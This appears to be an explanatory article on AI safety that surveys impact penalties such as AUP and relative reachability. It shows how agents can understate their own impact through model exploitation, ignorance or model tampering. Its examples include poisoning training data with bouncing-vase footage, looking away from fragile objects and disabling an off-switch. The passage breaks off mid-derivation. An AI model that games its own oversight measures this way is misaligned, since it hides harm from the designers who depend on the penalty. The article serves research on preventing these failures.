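# AI agents that game the predictions their impact penalty is computed from

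## What an impact penalty is and why its predictions matter

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent's actions change the world relative to some baseline. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes that the task does not require and that the designer did not think to forbid. Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. To steer the agent's choices, the penalty needs an estimate of a plan's impact before the agent acts, and that estimate usually comes from the agent's own learned predictions. The penalty therefore falls if the agent changes the world less, but also if its predictions underestimate the change.

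The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and a list of such harms is unlikely to be complete. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general. The crudest version measures how much the room differs from its starting state, but they noted that this penalty would make the robot resist every change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's policy with the future in which the robot stands still. Comparison with inaction remains common. *A Definition of Catastrophic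 Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature as penalising deviations from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

### A robot, a vase and two paths

Suppose the robot can cross the room by a short path of four steps that brushes past the vase, or by a long path of ten steps that keeps well clear of it. The robot is the *agent*. The *state* is the condition of the room at a given moment, including where the robot and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as stepping left or doing nothing (the "no-op"). The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action. In this example, it is 1 for arriving at the far side and −0.01 for every step. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Because the robot's camera may miss a vase behind a chair, the robot works from a *belief state*,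 which is its estimate of the state based on what it has observed and done.

The robot also needs predictions. A *world model* takes the current state and an action and predicts what happens next. A *value estimate*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is a single number that estimates the total reward the agent can obtain after taking action a in state s, usually with later rewards counting for less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail. An agent can step through alternative futures with a world model, whereas a value estimate gives it only the total.

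On reward alone the short path wins, with 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 against 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The penalised objective changes the comparison:

penalised reward = reward − λ × predicted impact

The penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of predicted impact. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) show that most proposals fit this form and differ in the baseline, the measure of deviation from it, and λ. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the form beyond robots, using surgery on early-stage patients as an illustration. Its objective is an outcome minus β times the rate of harm relative to a reference action.

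If one broken vase counts as one unit of impact and the short path breaks the vase half the time, that path's real impact averages 0.5. With λ = 0.5 and an accurate model, the short path scores 0.96 − 0.25 = 0.71, so the robot takes the long path, which scores 0.90. If the model instead predicts a 0.05 chance of breakage, the short path scores 0.96 − 0.025 = 0.935, and the robot takes it. The *prediction gap* is the real impact minus the predicted impact of the plan the agent chose, here 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

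The robot takes the short path if predicted impact falls below 0.12. A prediction of 0.2 would be badly wrong but still keep the vase safe, while a prediction of 0.11 would send the robot down the short path. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision critical" if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks first. Decision-critical error is a more useful measure for judging a penalty than average accuracy, because a model can be right about nearly everything in the room and wrong about the one thing that determines the ranking.

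One reason to expect errors about the vase is that the robot's reward does not include it. Wang and colleagues note that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that the agent needs in order to choose safely. Some world models learn only what planning for the task requires, and a robot using such a model could cross the room without the model representing the vase at all.

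Raising λ is a poor remedy for a prediction that is too low. With an accurate prediction, any λ above 0.12 protects the vase. With a predicted impact of 0.05, the designer needs a λ above 1.2, ten times as much, and with a predicted impact of zero, no λ is large enough. Lindner and colleagues also explain that too large a λ restricts effects that the task needs, while too small a λ leaves side effects in place. Designers commonly start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can jump straight from a λ at which the agent does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely.

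### Attainable utility preservation

Counting vases works only if the designer has thought of vases. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that avoids the list. Their starting point is that a damaging action tends to alter the agent's ability to do many other things: spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) therefore gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and penalises changes in its estimated ability to achieve them. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals prevented side effects in small grid worlds. Writing Qᵢ for the value estimate that belongs to auxiliary goal i, the definition is:

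Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

AUP divides the penalty by a scale term because the size of a reward is arbitrary. If the designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, the penalty and the scale would both grow tenfold and their ratio would not change. The absolute value makes AUP penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that.

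In this example, the robot has three auxiliary goals and is about to take the step that carries it past the vase. The value estimates below are invented. A broken vase makes the flower goal worthless, so a 50% chance of breakage halves the goal's value.

| Auxiliary goal | Q(s, no-op) | Q(s, step past vase) | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the flowers in the vase | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reach the charging dock | 5 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
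| Carry a parcel to the door | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

The penalty is 5.2 and the scale is 20, so their ratio is 0.26. With λ = 0.5, the reward for this step drops by 0.13, from −0.01 to −0.14. A step across clear floor shifts only the last two goals, so its reward drops by 0.5 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.005. Ignoring discounting and holding the scale fixed, the total reward is now 0.815 for the short path and 0.85 for the long one, so the robot takes the long one.

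Every number in the table is the agent's own estimate. In the basic version of AUP, the agent learns the auxiliary Q-values alongside its main task. After each move, it adjusts each estimate towards the reward the auxiliary goal would have given plus the best value it currently expects from the next state. Suppose the robot has never broken a vase, and its estimate for the flower goal stays at 10 whatever it does. The penalty for the step past the vase falls to 0.2, the charge falls to 0.005, and the formula no longer distinguishes that step from any other. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty converges to its correct value, but their proof assumes finitely many states and actions and unlimited exploration. An office robot never meets those conditions, least of all for actions that break things.

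When the estimates are good, the method can work very well. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, trained an agent in a grid world where it could shorten its path to a goal by smashing a vat. The reward was 1 for arriving and −0.01 per step, as in the vase example, and the penalty came from Q-values the agent had learned from its own experience under random rewards. In their simplest layout, the agent left 3.8% of the vats intact when trained on the task reward alone. With the penalty added, it took the longer path and left 99.5% intact. But this agent was in a simulation, where it could smash vats as often as it needed to learn what smashing does.

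### Baseline, measure and prediction model

*Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), divides the problem into three parts. To judge whether an action has low impact, an agent needs a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do.

The baseline could be the room as the robot found it, as it would be if the robot had never acted, or as it will be if the robot stops acting now. The measure has to pick out the changes people care about, because every action changes an enormous amount at the level of atoms. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who imagines that an agent's actions leave the Earth very slightly off balance, which significantly changes the planets' orbits within a billion years. A measure that adds up displaced mass would rank that effect far above the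 death of everyone on Earth.

The prediction model has to leave some effects out. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, and through it the timing of someone's conception. Naiff and Goel do not want an agent to weigh such effects, so they conclude that it should consider only the impact its own world model can predict. That model will be imperfect, because no agent knows exactly how the world works. The agent uses it for both sides of the comparison, and an error on either side can hide damage. The robot's model may wrongly predict that the vase will survive the short path. It may also wrongly predict that a draught is about to topple the vase anyway, in which case breaking it counts as no change.

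Naiff and Goel draw two further problems from this dependence. One is that as the agent refines its model, its concept of impact may drift from what people mean by the word. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives an extreme case. Early in training, an agent's causal model may link each action to only a few things, so actions differ in how much they affect. A more capable successor may learn that every action affects everything, if only infinitesimally. If the penalty merely counts affected things, all actions then receive the same maximum penalty, and it no longer influences which one the agent chooses.

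The other problem is tampering. Naiff and Goel state that because the agent's own world model determines its impact score, the agent has an incentive to change that model so that it "believes" it is having low impact when it is not. They compare this with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. They consider the incentive to tamper with a world model stronger, because doing so helps the agent reach goals in the real world as well as obtain a good signal. For example, a robot whose model no longer predicts breakage gets across the room sooner. But a falsified model also leads to worse plans, since a robot whose model predicts that vases bounce will not steer around the shards.

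Naiff and Goel offer no formal argument for the incentive, and it need not arise in every design. Much depends on which model scores the decision to tamper. If the present model does, it can still predict that the plan ends with a broken vase, whatever the altered model would predict later. Naiff and Goel said they kept their treatment of both problems short because the literature on them, as it bears on low impact, was "lacking". In a footnote elsewhere in the review, they assume that the agent leaves its world model alone, as many designs tacitly do.

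### Three routes to an understated penalty

Tampering is only one of the ways in which predicted impact can end up below real impact, and the ways call for different defences.

The most ordinary case is *model exploitation*, in which the agent, without changing the model, chooses a plan that looks good because the model is wrong about it. Suppose the robot compares fifty variants of the short path, and its model overstates the danger to the vase on some and understates it on others. The variant with the lowest predicted impact is likely to be one whose danger the model understates. Ranking plans by their predicted score is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Wang and colleagues observe that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. They add that a policy trained on outcomes the model predicted can keep the model's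 biases after the agent has stopped using the model.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an agent in a text adventure game that tried the command "dance" in a closet. The world model simulating the game returned a message that dancing was impossible there, but also awarded ten points. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried "sing" next. This error inflated a reward, but an error that lowers a penalty affects the objective in the same way. According to Arbital, the more a sound penalty would hamper the agent, the more the agent can gain from any flaw in an unsound one.

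An agent can also lower its penalty through *ignorance or unpredictability*, even if its model contains no mistake. This is possible when the penalty counts only foreseeable effects, which is a reasonable design choice. Arbital raises the question of whether an agent may then release poison into the environment as long as it does not know who will get hurt. In the vase example, suppose a shelf holds ten vases and a shove is certain to break exactly one, but there is no way to tell which. Each vase has a 90% chance of surviving, so a penalty that compares the most likely condition of each vase with the baseline is zero, although the real impact is one broken vase. A penalty on the expected number of broken vases avoids this problem, since it comes to 10 × 0.1 = 1. Ignorance therefore helps the agent only if the penalty treats uncertainty in the wrong way, in which case a robot could also gain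 by keeping its camera pointed away from the shelf.

In *model tampering*, unlike the other two, the agent changes the model or beliefs used to compute the penalty. The robot might fill its training data with footage of rubber vases bouncing off the floor. After the next update, its model would predict that nothing breaks on the short path, so the penalty would disappear even though the real vase is as fragile as before. Checking the model's accuracy before deployment would not catch this, because the agent could make an accurate model inaccurate later.

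## Listing the predictions each penalty depends on

Exploitation, ignorance and tampering all work through estimated numbers, so a designer judging an impact penalty can start by listing those numbers. The designer writes out the formula and marks every quantity that nobody can observe when the agent chooses its action. For each one, the designer notes who estimates it, from what experience, and which direction of error lowers the penalty. An error that raises the penalty makes the agent too timid, which reduces its performance but does not hide damage.

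### Probabilities with the AI on and off

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that would restrain even an AI far more capable than people. Their agent maximises u − μR, where u is the task's utility, R is the penalty and μ is its weight. The baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the switch-on signal travels through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI has low impact if the world given X closely resembles the world given ¬X.

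The two worlds will always differ atom by atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare them using millions or billions of coarse variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one complete set of values for these variables, one version of the penalty is:

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

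Both probabilities are the AI's predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein state that the AI calculates the penalty with its own probability module. Nobody needs to measure the variables precisely, because they only define which futures count as different.

Impact looks small if the AI's two distributions are too close together. Suppose the only variable is whether a reservoir will be full next year, and the true probability is 0.9 with the AI off and 0.3 with it on, so R should be 0.6. If the AI fails to work out that its plan drains the reservoir, it might predict 0.85 with itself on, and R falls to 0.05. It could also correctly predict 0.3 with itself on, but put the probability with itself off at 0.35 because it wrongly expects a drought. R is again 0.05.

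Vague predictions can have the same effect. Suppose the AI spreads its belief evenly over a thousand possible futures if it is on, and over a thousand different ones if it is off. The two sets don't overlap, yet the largest difference in probability for any single future is only 0.001. Adding up the differences would instead give the highest possible score. Armstrong and Levinstein noticed that poor prediction tends to bring the probabilities with the AI on and off closer together. They counted this as an advantage because it helps separate small accidental effects, which are hard to foresee, from large deliberate ones. That is reasonable for an AI's effect on the weather, but poor prediction also lowers the penalty for serious damage that the AI fails to foresee.

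Two variants add items to the list. In one, R measures how much knowing X changes the expected value of many different utility functions. A footnote suggests that the AI itself might select those functions, in which case it would choose how its impact is measured as well as make the measurement. In the other, low impact means that an observer decades later could not tell whether the AI had ever run. The AI must estimate what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude from the surviving evidence, and a designer would find that estimate very hard to check. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention the processing of inputs before they reach the probability module. If R is sloppily defined, a change in that processing could change what R measures. Their proposal is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large any of these errors would be in practice.

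### States the agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, chose a quantity that an agent can learn in a small environment, namely which states it can still get to. A simpler penalty would charge the agent for losing the ability to return to the baseline state. But that penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging the loss over all N states:

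penalty = (1/N) × Σₛ max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

In the simplest case, reach(x, s) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from state x to state s, and 0 otherwise. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose all 100 states of a world stay reachable if the agent does nothing, and an action makes 20 of them unreachable. The penalty should be 20/100 = 0.20. If the agent wrongly believes it could restore 15 of the 20, it counts only five as lost, so the penalty is 0.05 and the prediction gap is 0.15. With λ = 1 and an extra task reward of 0.10 for the action, an agent with accurate beliefs would expect a net loss of 0.10 and decline, while the mistaken agent expects a net gain of 0.05 and goes ahead.

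A mistake about the baseline can produce the same number. If the agent knows that it could not restore the 15 states but wrongly thinks they were already out of reach, it again counts five lost states. Impact therefore looks small if the agent is too optimistic about repairing damage or too pessimistic about what it could have done before.

The baseline also requires a prediction about inaction. Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines from the vase example. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to stop a diner from eating a dish of sushi. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that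 step alone.

However, a stepwise comparison can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the agent compares the two states. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. They run one rollout from the current state and one from the baseline state, and replace each reach value in the penalty with a weighted average along the rollout:

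rollout reach(x, s) = (1 − γ) × [reach(x₀, s) + γ reach(x₁, s) + γ² reach(x₂, s) + …]

Here x₀ is x itself, x₁ and x₂ are the states that follow as the agent stands still, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later states less weight. With rollouts, the penalty also depends on a world model. If that model wrongly predicts that the belt will stop before the edge, the agent may get almost no penalty for putting a vase on the belt.

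Even with an accurate rollout, the penalty can miss damage if doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent estimated reachability from the transitions it had seen. It initially assumed that it could not get from any state to any other, and added routes as it discovered them. This is cautious when the undiscovered route starts from the current state, because the action then looks worse than it is, but an undiscovered route from the baseline hides a loss. For example, a robot that has never learned that it can water the flowers will not register losing that ability. To predict the outcomes of inaction, the agent was given a perfect model of the environment.

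Agents trained for 10,000 episodes in small grid worlds, and their scores were averaged over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the unsafe behaviour. In one world, the shortest path required pushing a box into a corner, and the agent could not get it out again. Agents with no penalty scored 0 there, as did agents with the simpler penalty for losing access to the baseline. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1. The stepwise inaction baseline also performed well in the sushi and conveyor-belt worlds.

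These results depended on information that a designer would not normally have. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average score, which included safety and which the agent could not see. They acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical beyond grid worlds, because it compares all pairs of states and uses a simulator for the baseline.

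### Auxiliary Q-values learned alongside the task

AUP uses auxiliary Q-values instead of reachability. For each goal, it uses one Q-value for the proposed action and one for the no-op. In the tabular version, the agent stores a separate Q-value for every combination of state, action and goal.

Let eₐ be the error in the estimate for the action and e₀ the error in the estimate for the no-op. The contribution of one goal to the penalty is then:

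|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op) + eₐ − e₀|

If the two errors are equal, they cancel. If only one estimate is wrong, its error remains. The flower goal from the vase example shows the difference:

| Estimates for the flower goal | Q(s, no-op) | Q(s, step past vase) | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Both too high by 3 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Only the step too high, by 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
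| Only the no-op too low, by 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

A shared error cancels only in the difference. AUP also divides the penalty by the sum of the no-op values, which a shared error changes. In the vase example, raising both flower estimates by 3 increases that sum from 20 to 23 and lowers the scaled penalty from 0.26 to about 0.23. A designer who uses this scaling should check for general overestimation as well as for errors in particular actions.

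Random errors do not usually hide impact on average. If an action truly changes nothing, an error of +1 or −1 in its Q-value produces a penalty of 1, which makes the agent more reluctant to act. An error is dangerous when it moves the value of a harmful action towards the value of doing nothing, which shrinks the penalty. Tabular learning allows such errors because each update changes only the entries for the state and action the agent has just experienced.

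Correct Q-values can also understate delayed effects. An auxiliary Q-value is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it can after the present action. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), while waiting and disabling it at the next step is worth γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.996, these values are 250 and 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

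They solved this by predicting what follows if the agent does nothing for several steps after each alternative, then comparing the auxiliary values at the end. This closes the gap, but the penalty now depends on a world model as well as the Q-values.

Turner and colleagues tested both versions in five grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. They trained the model-free agent for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each, and it acted at random in the first 4,000. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing the task. Its evaluation score also included a deduction of 2 for a side effect, which the agent did not observe. The planning agents looked nine steps ahead with perfect models, and the planning version of AUP took its auxiliary Q-values from the model-free agent. The relative reachability agent used the full inaction baseline rather than the stepwise one.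 The table shows which agents achieved the best available outcome in each world.

| Agent | Crate near a corner | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase on a belt | Pallet moving towards a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with a perfect model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

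Model-free AUP failed in the off-switch world because of the delayed effect. The experiments also gave slight evidence that the quality of the estimates matters. In the crate world, performance fell as γ approached 1, which Turner and colleagues attribute to the agent needing more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

### Why small grid worlds could hardly reveal the loophole

The grid worlds were good tests of baselines and measures, exposing problems such as the incentive to put the vase back on the belt and the failure to penalise delayed effects. They showed little about what happens when predictions are wrong, because the agents had either perfect models or many chances to correct their estimates.

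In the tabular AUP experiment, 4,000 random episodes of up to 20 steps give at most 80,000 steps. A world with 50 states and five actions has 250 state–action pairs, so an agent could try each pair about 320 times on average, though some far more often than others. Turner and colleagues also set the learning rate to 1, so each update completely replaces the old estimate. This lets the values settle quickly in a deterministic environment, though it would be unstable in a noisy one.

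As in the vat simulation, exploration also did no lasting harm, because each episode began with the crate back in place. To exploit a prediction error, an agent needs a harmful action whose impact it still underestimates after training. These worlds probably contained few such actions, and an agent with only five moves and 20 steps had little opportunity to search for them. Success in a grid world is therefore evidence that a penalty leads to good choices when its predictions are right.

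### One learned goal in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move or die. The agent earns rewards for creating some patterns and removing others. Green patterns do not affect its reward, but they are often fragile and close to where it works. To measure side effects, the benchmark simulates the level without the agent and compares the result with what happened when the agent acted. The agent does not do this calculation, which Wainwright and Eckersley intended only for testing. They suggested that agents might learn their own approximate simulations to estimate side effects. Those estimates would again depend on the agent's predictions.

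*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to SafeLife, where levels have billions of possible states, too many for a practical table of Q-values. The agent first took 100,000 random steps to collect images of the game. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, then learned to reduce each image to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned Q-values for that reward. Turner and colleagues then froze the Q-network and trained the agent on its actual task for 3.9 million steps, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

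They compared the result with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Task reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns among randomly growing cells | 39% | 111% |

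Turner and colleagues ran most comparisons on four sets of eight levels, with five random seeds per set, and evaluated the agents on the levels they were trained on. The reductions are real, because the benchmark measures the state of the game rather than the agent's predictions. But their size varied, and in a separate set of runs on the first task, side effects under the default settings were still just over half of PPO's.

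The remaining damage may have occurred because the Q-network underestimated the impact of some actions, because λ was too low, or because the auxiliary goal did not depend much on the green cells. The comparison with PPO cannot distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator would need to compare the penalty the agent predicted for each action with the damage that followed.

In this design, learned errors in either the autoencoder or the Q-network could hide impact. The autoencoder determines which changes can affect the auxiliary reward, which is a single number. If destroying a green pattern makes no difference to that number now or later, even a perfect Q-network will assign no penalty. Turner and colleagues define the penalty with optimal Q-values but describe the learned values as a "stand-in" for them. If the Q-network has not learned to distinguish a harmful action from the no-op,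 it will give both similar values, and the penalty will be close to zero.

Freezing the Q-network prevents the agent from changing it during the main task, but also prevents the network from learning from new mistakes. The network learned from the behaviour of a policy pursuing the auxiliary goal. The final agent pursues a different goal and may reach situations that this policy rarely encountered.

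Some results suggest that estimation errors did matter. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels and, for most numbers of levels, with the number of autoencoder dimensions. Turner and colleagues found that auxiliary rewards with more dimensions were harder to learn, and suspected that this produced poorer Q-values. Raising the penalty weight did not solve the problem. At a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

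A simpler penalty is based on which cells differ from their starting state, so it needs no prediction of future value. It reduced side effects more than AUP in the removal task and in the creation task with more green cells, but the agent also lost more reward. When cells were growing at random, the agent usually earned no reward. This penalty avoids errors in predicted value, but a poor baseline can still make it unusable.

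Later work has extended AUP. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) brings together the two sets of experiments and adds theory about why the method works. It leaves open how many auxiliary goals a designer needs, since the grid worlds required over a dozen while a single goal worked best in SafeLife. In their vat experiment, Tong and colleagues used the stepwise inaction baseline and aimed to penalise only negative effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) brings AUP into research on supervising AI systems. It also defines the penalty with optimal Q-values, so anyone who builds such a system still has to decide how to estimate them.

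The table below lists the predictions that each of the four designs depends on. If a penalty depends on more than one kind of prediction, each kind has its own row, because a designer can replace or test one without changing the others.

| Design | Quantity predicted | Who predicts it | Error that hides impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact penalty | Probabilities of possible futures with the AI on and off | The AI's own probability module | The two distributions are too similar |
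| Stepwise relative reachability | States within reach after the action and after inaction | The agent, from transitions it has seen | Lost states seem recoverable, or seem to have been out of reach already |
| Stepwise relative reachability | What happens during inaction | A perfect model in the experiments | The model misses delayed damage, or predicts the same damage without the action |
| Tabular AUP | Q-values of the action and the no-op for each auxiliary goal | The agent, while learning its task | An error in one value narrows the difference, or a shared overestimate inflates the scale |
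| Tabular AUP with rollouts | What happens if the agent then does nothing | A perfect model in the experiments | The model misses a delayed effect |
| AUP in SafeLife | A one-number summary of the game, used as the auxiliary reward | An autoencoder trained on random exploration | The summary does not register what the agent damages |
| AUP in SafeLife | Q-values of the action and the no-op for that reward | A network trained beforehand and then frozen | The network gives a harmful action nearly the same value as the no-op |

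## Calculating how much impact the search for plans can hide

Model exploitation can occur even when the model does not understate impact on average. A designer who tested the model on randomly picked plans might find no bias, yet the agent's search would still favour plans whose impact the model understates. The prediction gap for the chosen plan is therefore positive on average, and it tends to grow with the number of plans the agent compares.

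### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In decision analysis, an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler showed that the recommended option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it matches the true value on average.

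Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54.

An impact penalty makes the agent look for low predictions instead of high ones. Suppose every plan has a real impact of 10 and earns the same reward, and prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the lowest prediction the agent can expect to find.

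| Plans compared | z | Lowest predicted impact | Real impact | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.3 | 10 | 9.7 |

Here z is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, and the lowest prediction is 10 − 2z. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for z. For a quick calculation, Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate it as Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/N)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Their formula gives 2.49 for 100 plans, close to the exact 2.51.

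More searching doesn't lower the real impact in this example, because there is no better plan to find. The gap grows slowly with N, but N can be very large. The planning agents in the AUP grid worlds had five actions and looked nine steps ahead, giving 5⁹ (about 1.95 million) action sequences. Many of these sequences pass through the same states and therefore share errors, so the effective number is much smaller.

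The direction of the effect is the same even if the errors aren't normal or independent. Ben-Haim gives a short proof, which carries over to impact as follows. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest predicted impact. That plan's predicted impact is no higher than that of the plan with the lowest real impact, and its real impact is no lower, so its prediction gap is at least as large. Prediction errors don't affect which plan has the lowest real impact, so that plan's gap averages zero, and the chosen plan's gap must average zero or more.

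The same proof works for penalised reward if the agent knows each plan's reward exactly. Any difference between the expected and actual score then comes from the penalty and equals λ times the prediction gap.

Real differences between plans make the gap smaller, because a plan that is clearly best will usually be chosen even without a favorable error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.85 for identical options. With a spacing of two, these figures are 92% and 0.21. The original 2006 paper put the disappointment at 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation, so its figures understate how much of the effect remains when options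 differ.

Shared errors also reduce the gap. Suppose two plans each have a real impact of 10, and each prediction is equally likely to be 8 or 12. If the errors are independent, the lower prediction is 8 three times out of four and averages 9, so the gap is 1. If the model always makes the same error about both plans, the lower prediction averages 10 and the gap disappears. If the errors are always opposite, one prediction is always 8 and the gap is 2. A shared error can still matter when the agent compares acting with the no-op, which has zero impact by definition under a stepwise baseline. An error that makes every plan look harmless then favours acting.

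### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, which began as the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits that version to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Strathern. In an impact penalty, predicted impact is the measure, and it becomes a target once the agent chooses plans to keep it low.

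*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, following work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four can affect an impact penalty:

- *Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. The optimizer's curse is of this kind.
- *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. An agent might find a plan unlike any that its model learned from.
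- *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the agent selects for a feature that accompanies the goal without producing it. If the short plans in the training data were harmless because they were simple, a model may learn to predict low impact for every short plan, including the one that brushes past the vase.
- *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when the agent manipulates the measure, as in model tampering. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of imperfect reward models, did not expect to capture this kind because its models were too weak to attempt it.

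*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics can be used to correct for it. To make the correction, a designer needs to know how much of the variation between predictions comes from error.

### A formula for the prediction gap

The following calculation is an illustration rather than a published result. It extends the first example to plans that differ in real impact and reward. An agent compares N plans, and each plan has:

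- a reward R, which the agent knows exactly, with standard deviation σ_R across plans
- a real impact I, with a mean of 10 and standard deviation τ
- a prediction error e, with a mean of zero and standard deviation σ.

The predicted impact is I + e, and the plan's score is S = R − λ(I + e). Assume that R, I and e are normally distributed and independent of one another, and that each plan is independent of the others. The variance of the score is then:

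V = σ_R² + λ²(τ² + σ²)

On average, the best of the N scores is z√V above the mean score. For normal variables, a score that is x above the mean changes the expected error by x × Cov(e, S)/V, where Cov(e, S) is the covariance of the error and the score. A positive error lowers the score by λ times its size, so this covariance is −λσ². Substituting z√V for x gives an expected error of −λσ²z/√V. The prediction gap is real impact minus predicted impact, or −e, so:

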